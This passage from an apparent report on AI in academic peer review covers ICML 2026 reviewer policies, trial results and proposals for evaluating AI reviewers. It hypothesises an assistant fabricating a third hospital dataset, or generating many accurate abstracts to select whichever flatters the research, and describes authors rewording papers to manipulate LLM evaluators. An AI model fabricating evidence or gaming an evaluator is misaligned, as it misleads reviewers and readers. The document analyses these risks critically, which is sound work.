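An honest assistant would start by asking whether the author has more data or can get some. Suppose the author finds a third dataset, and the program's accuracy is 91% and 89% at the first two hospitals but 74% at the third. The paper can now give potential users an important warning, and the author has to remove "across hospitals" from the claim. If no third dataset is available, the assistant should suggest making the narrower claim and acknowledging the criticism as a limitation.

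A tailoring assistant would try several descriptions of the two datasets and keep whichever scored highest, and it might well get the better score. In Li and Wang's experiment, narrowing a paper's claims lowered AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.29 points. An assistant that recommends the honest revision should tell the author that the predicted score may fall and explain why the revision is still right.

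### Developers' rules for their models

AI developers publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists not deceiving third parties on a user's behalf as a standard of good professional conduct. It also says that persuasive writing requested by a user does not count as lying. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to mislead users or facilitate illicit behaviour.

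An assistant that followed Anthropic's standard would refuse to make up the third hospital. One that followed OpenAI's rule would probably refuse too, at least where the invention amounts to fraud. Both documents are less clear about truthful tailoring. If an assistant writes 20 accurate abstracts and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, it hasn't lied, and people have always chosen words to make a good impression, but the selected abstract may leave reviewers with a higher opinion of the research than the evidence supports.

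A developer could settle much of this with a narrower rule. The assistant would help with any accurate wording but tell the user when an edit raises the predicted score without adding information or making the text clearer. The user would still decide whether to make the edit.

### Conference policies and trials

ICML 2026 used two policies for reviewers. The conservative one banned LLMs at every stage. The permissive one allowed reviewers to use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper's quality, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review. Authors insisted on the conservative policy for 29.4% of main-track papers.

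The permissive policy rules out the uses most exposed to tailoring, because wording that gets a better evaluation from an LLM matters less if the LLM does not evaluate the paper. Such wording could still influence a reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain the X-ray paper, since the summary may repeat the word "complementary".

Among the randomly assigned papers and reviewers, the policy made almost no difference to decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores of 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer, and the committee members who oversaw them rated them slightly higher.

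The trial did not compare tailored and untailored papers, so it does not show that AI help is harmless when papers have been tailored. Reviewers' behaviour also differed less between the two policies than the rules did. Pangram's detector classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the permissive policy. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported at least one use that the policy prohibited.

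According to Baumann and colleagues, ICML used marked PDFs to catch reviewers who broke the ban, flagged about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

Baumann and colleagues propose three requirements for any AI system that a conference uses in reviewing at scale:

- The organisers should test whether authors can manipulate it, including by ordinary rewriting.
- It should be accurate, with an acceptable rate of false alarms.
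- The organisers should publish its instructions, the model version and how they use it.

The manipulation and accuracy requirements closely match the rewording and error tests, but neither has a pass mark. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates as high as 35%, while Zubeldia and colleagues found rates below 10% for most systems. The two figures may count different things, which is a reason to agree on a definition of false positives before setting a limit.

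The transparency requirement makes tailoring easier. Once a conference publishes its evaluator's instructions and model version, any author can build a near-copy and revise against it. But outsiders need those details to find the evaluator's biases. Publishing them does little harm if the evaluator passes the rewording test. If it fails, the conference could give the details to independent auditors before the deadline and publish them after the decisions, though authors could then use them to prepare for the following year.

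Two other conferences designed experiments on AI reviewing in 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. Committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is more cautious. According to Baumann and colleagues, authors see AI reviews only after replying to the human ones, and then rate the AI reviews for accuracy and relevance. The AI reviews play no part in the decision, so authors gain nothing by tailoring that submission to them.

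The published descriptions of both experiments give their designs but no results. Neither design includes pairs of papers that differ only in presentation, so the results may show whether AI improves reviews but not whether authors can exploit it.

Conferences can also use AI to check reviews instead of papers. Baumann and colleagues cite a randomized study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which 27% of reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a similar pilot, in which a tool flags possible problems in reviews. Authors have little reason to tailor their papers to such a tool, because it does not judge the papers.

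### Separating feedback from decisions

Chenhao Tan's team at the University of Chicago distinguishes reviewing that helps authors improve a paper from gatekeeping, or deciding whether to accept it. The team built an open-source tool, OpenAIReview, to give authors feedback. Tan is wary of fully automating acceptance decisions, which depend on judgements of originality and significance.

Authors seem to want a similar division. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2026), a survey of authors' responses to AI reviews, reports that 96.4% of respondents would use AI to check their own work before submission, and 76.8% wanted conferences to obtain explicit consent before using AI in review.

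*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) proposes a journal workflow that connects the two functions. An AI system trained for the journal would examine each paper before the human reviewers do, and the authors could reply to its report. In their reply, the X-ray authors could say that they have no third dataset instead of disguising the fact. The journal would also keep records to measure the system's errors. Human reviewers who see the report might repeat its mistakes, which would make their opinions less independent. Bhargava and colleagues analysed the workflow with a mathematical model but have not tried it at a journal.

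Keeping feedback confidential, as ICML did with Google's tool, protects authors who admit weaknesses while they are still revising. But authors can still tailor their papers to the tool's model if the conference's reviewers use the same model to reach their decisions. Preventing this requires deciding judges that differ from the feedback tool and have access to evidence that rewording can't change.
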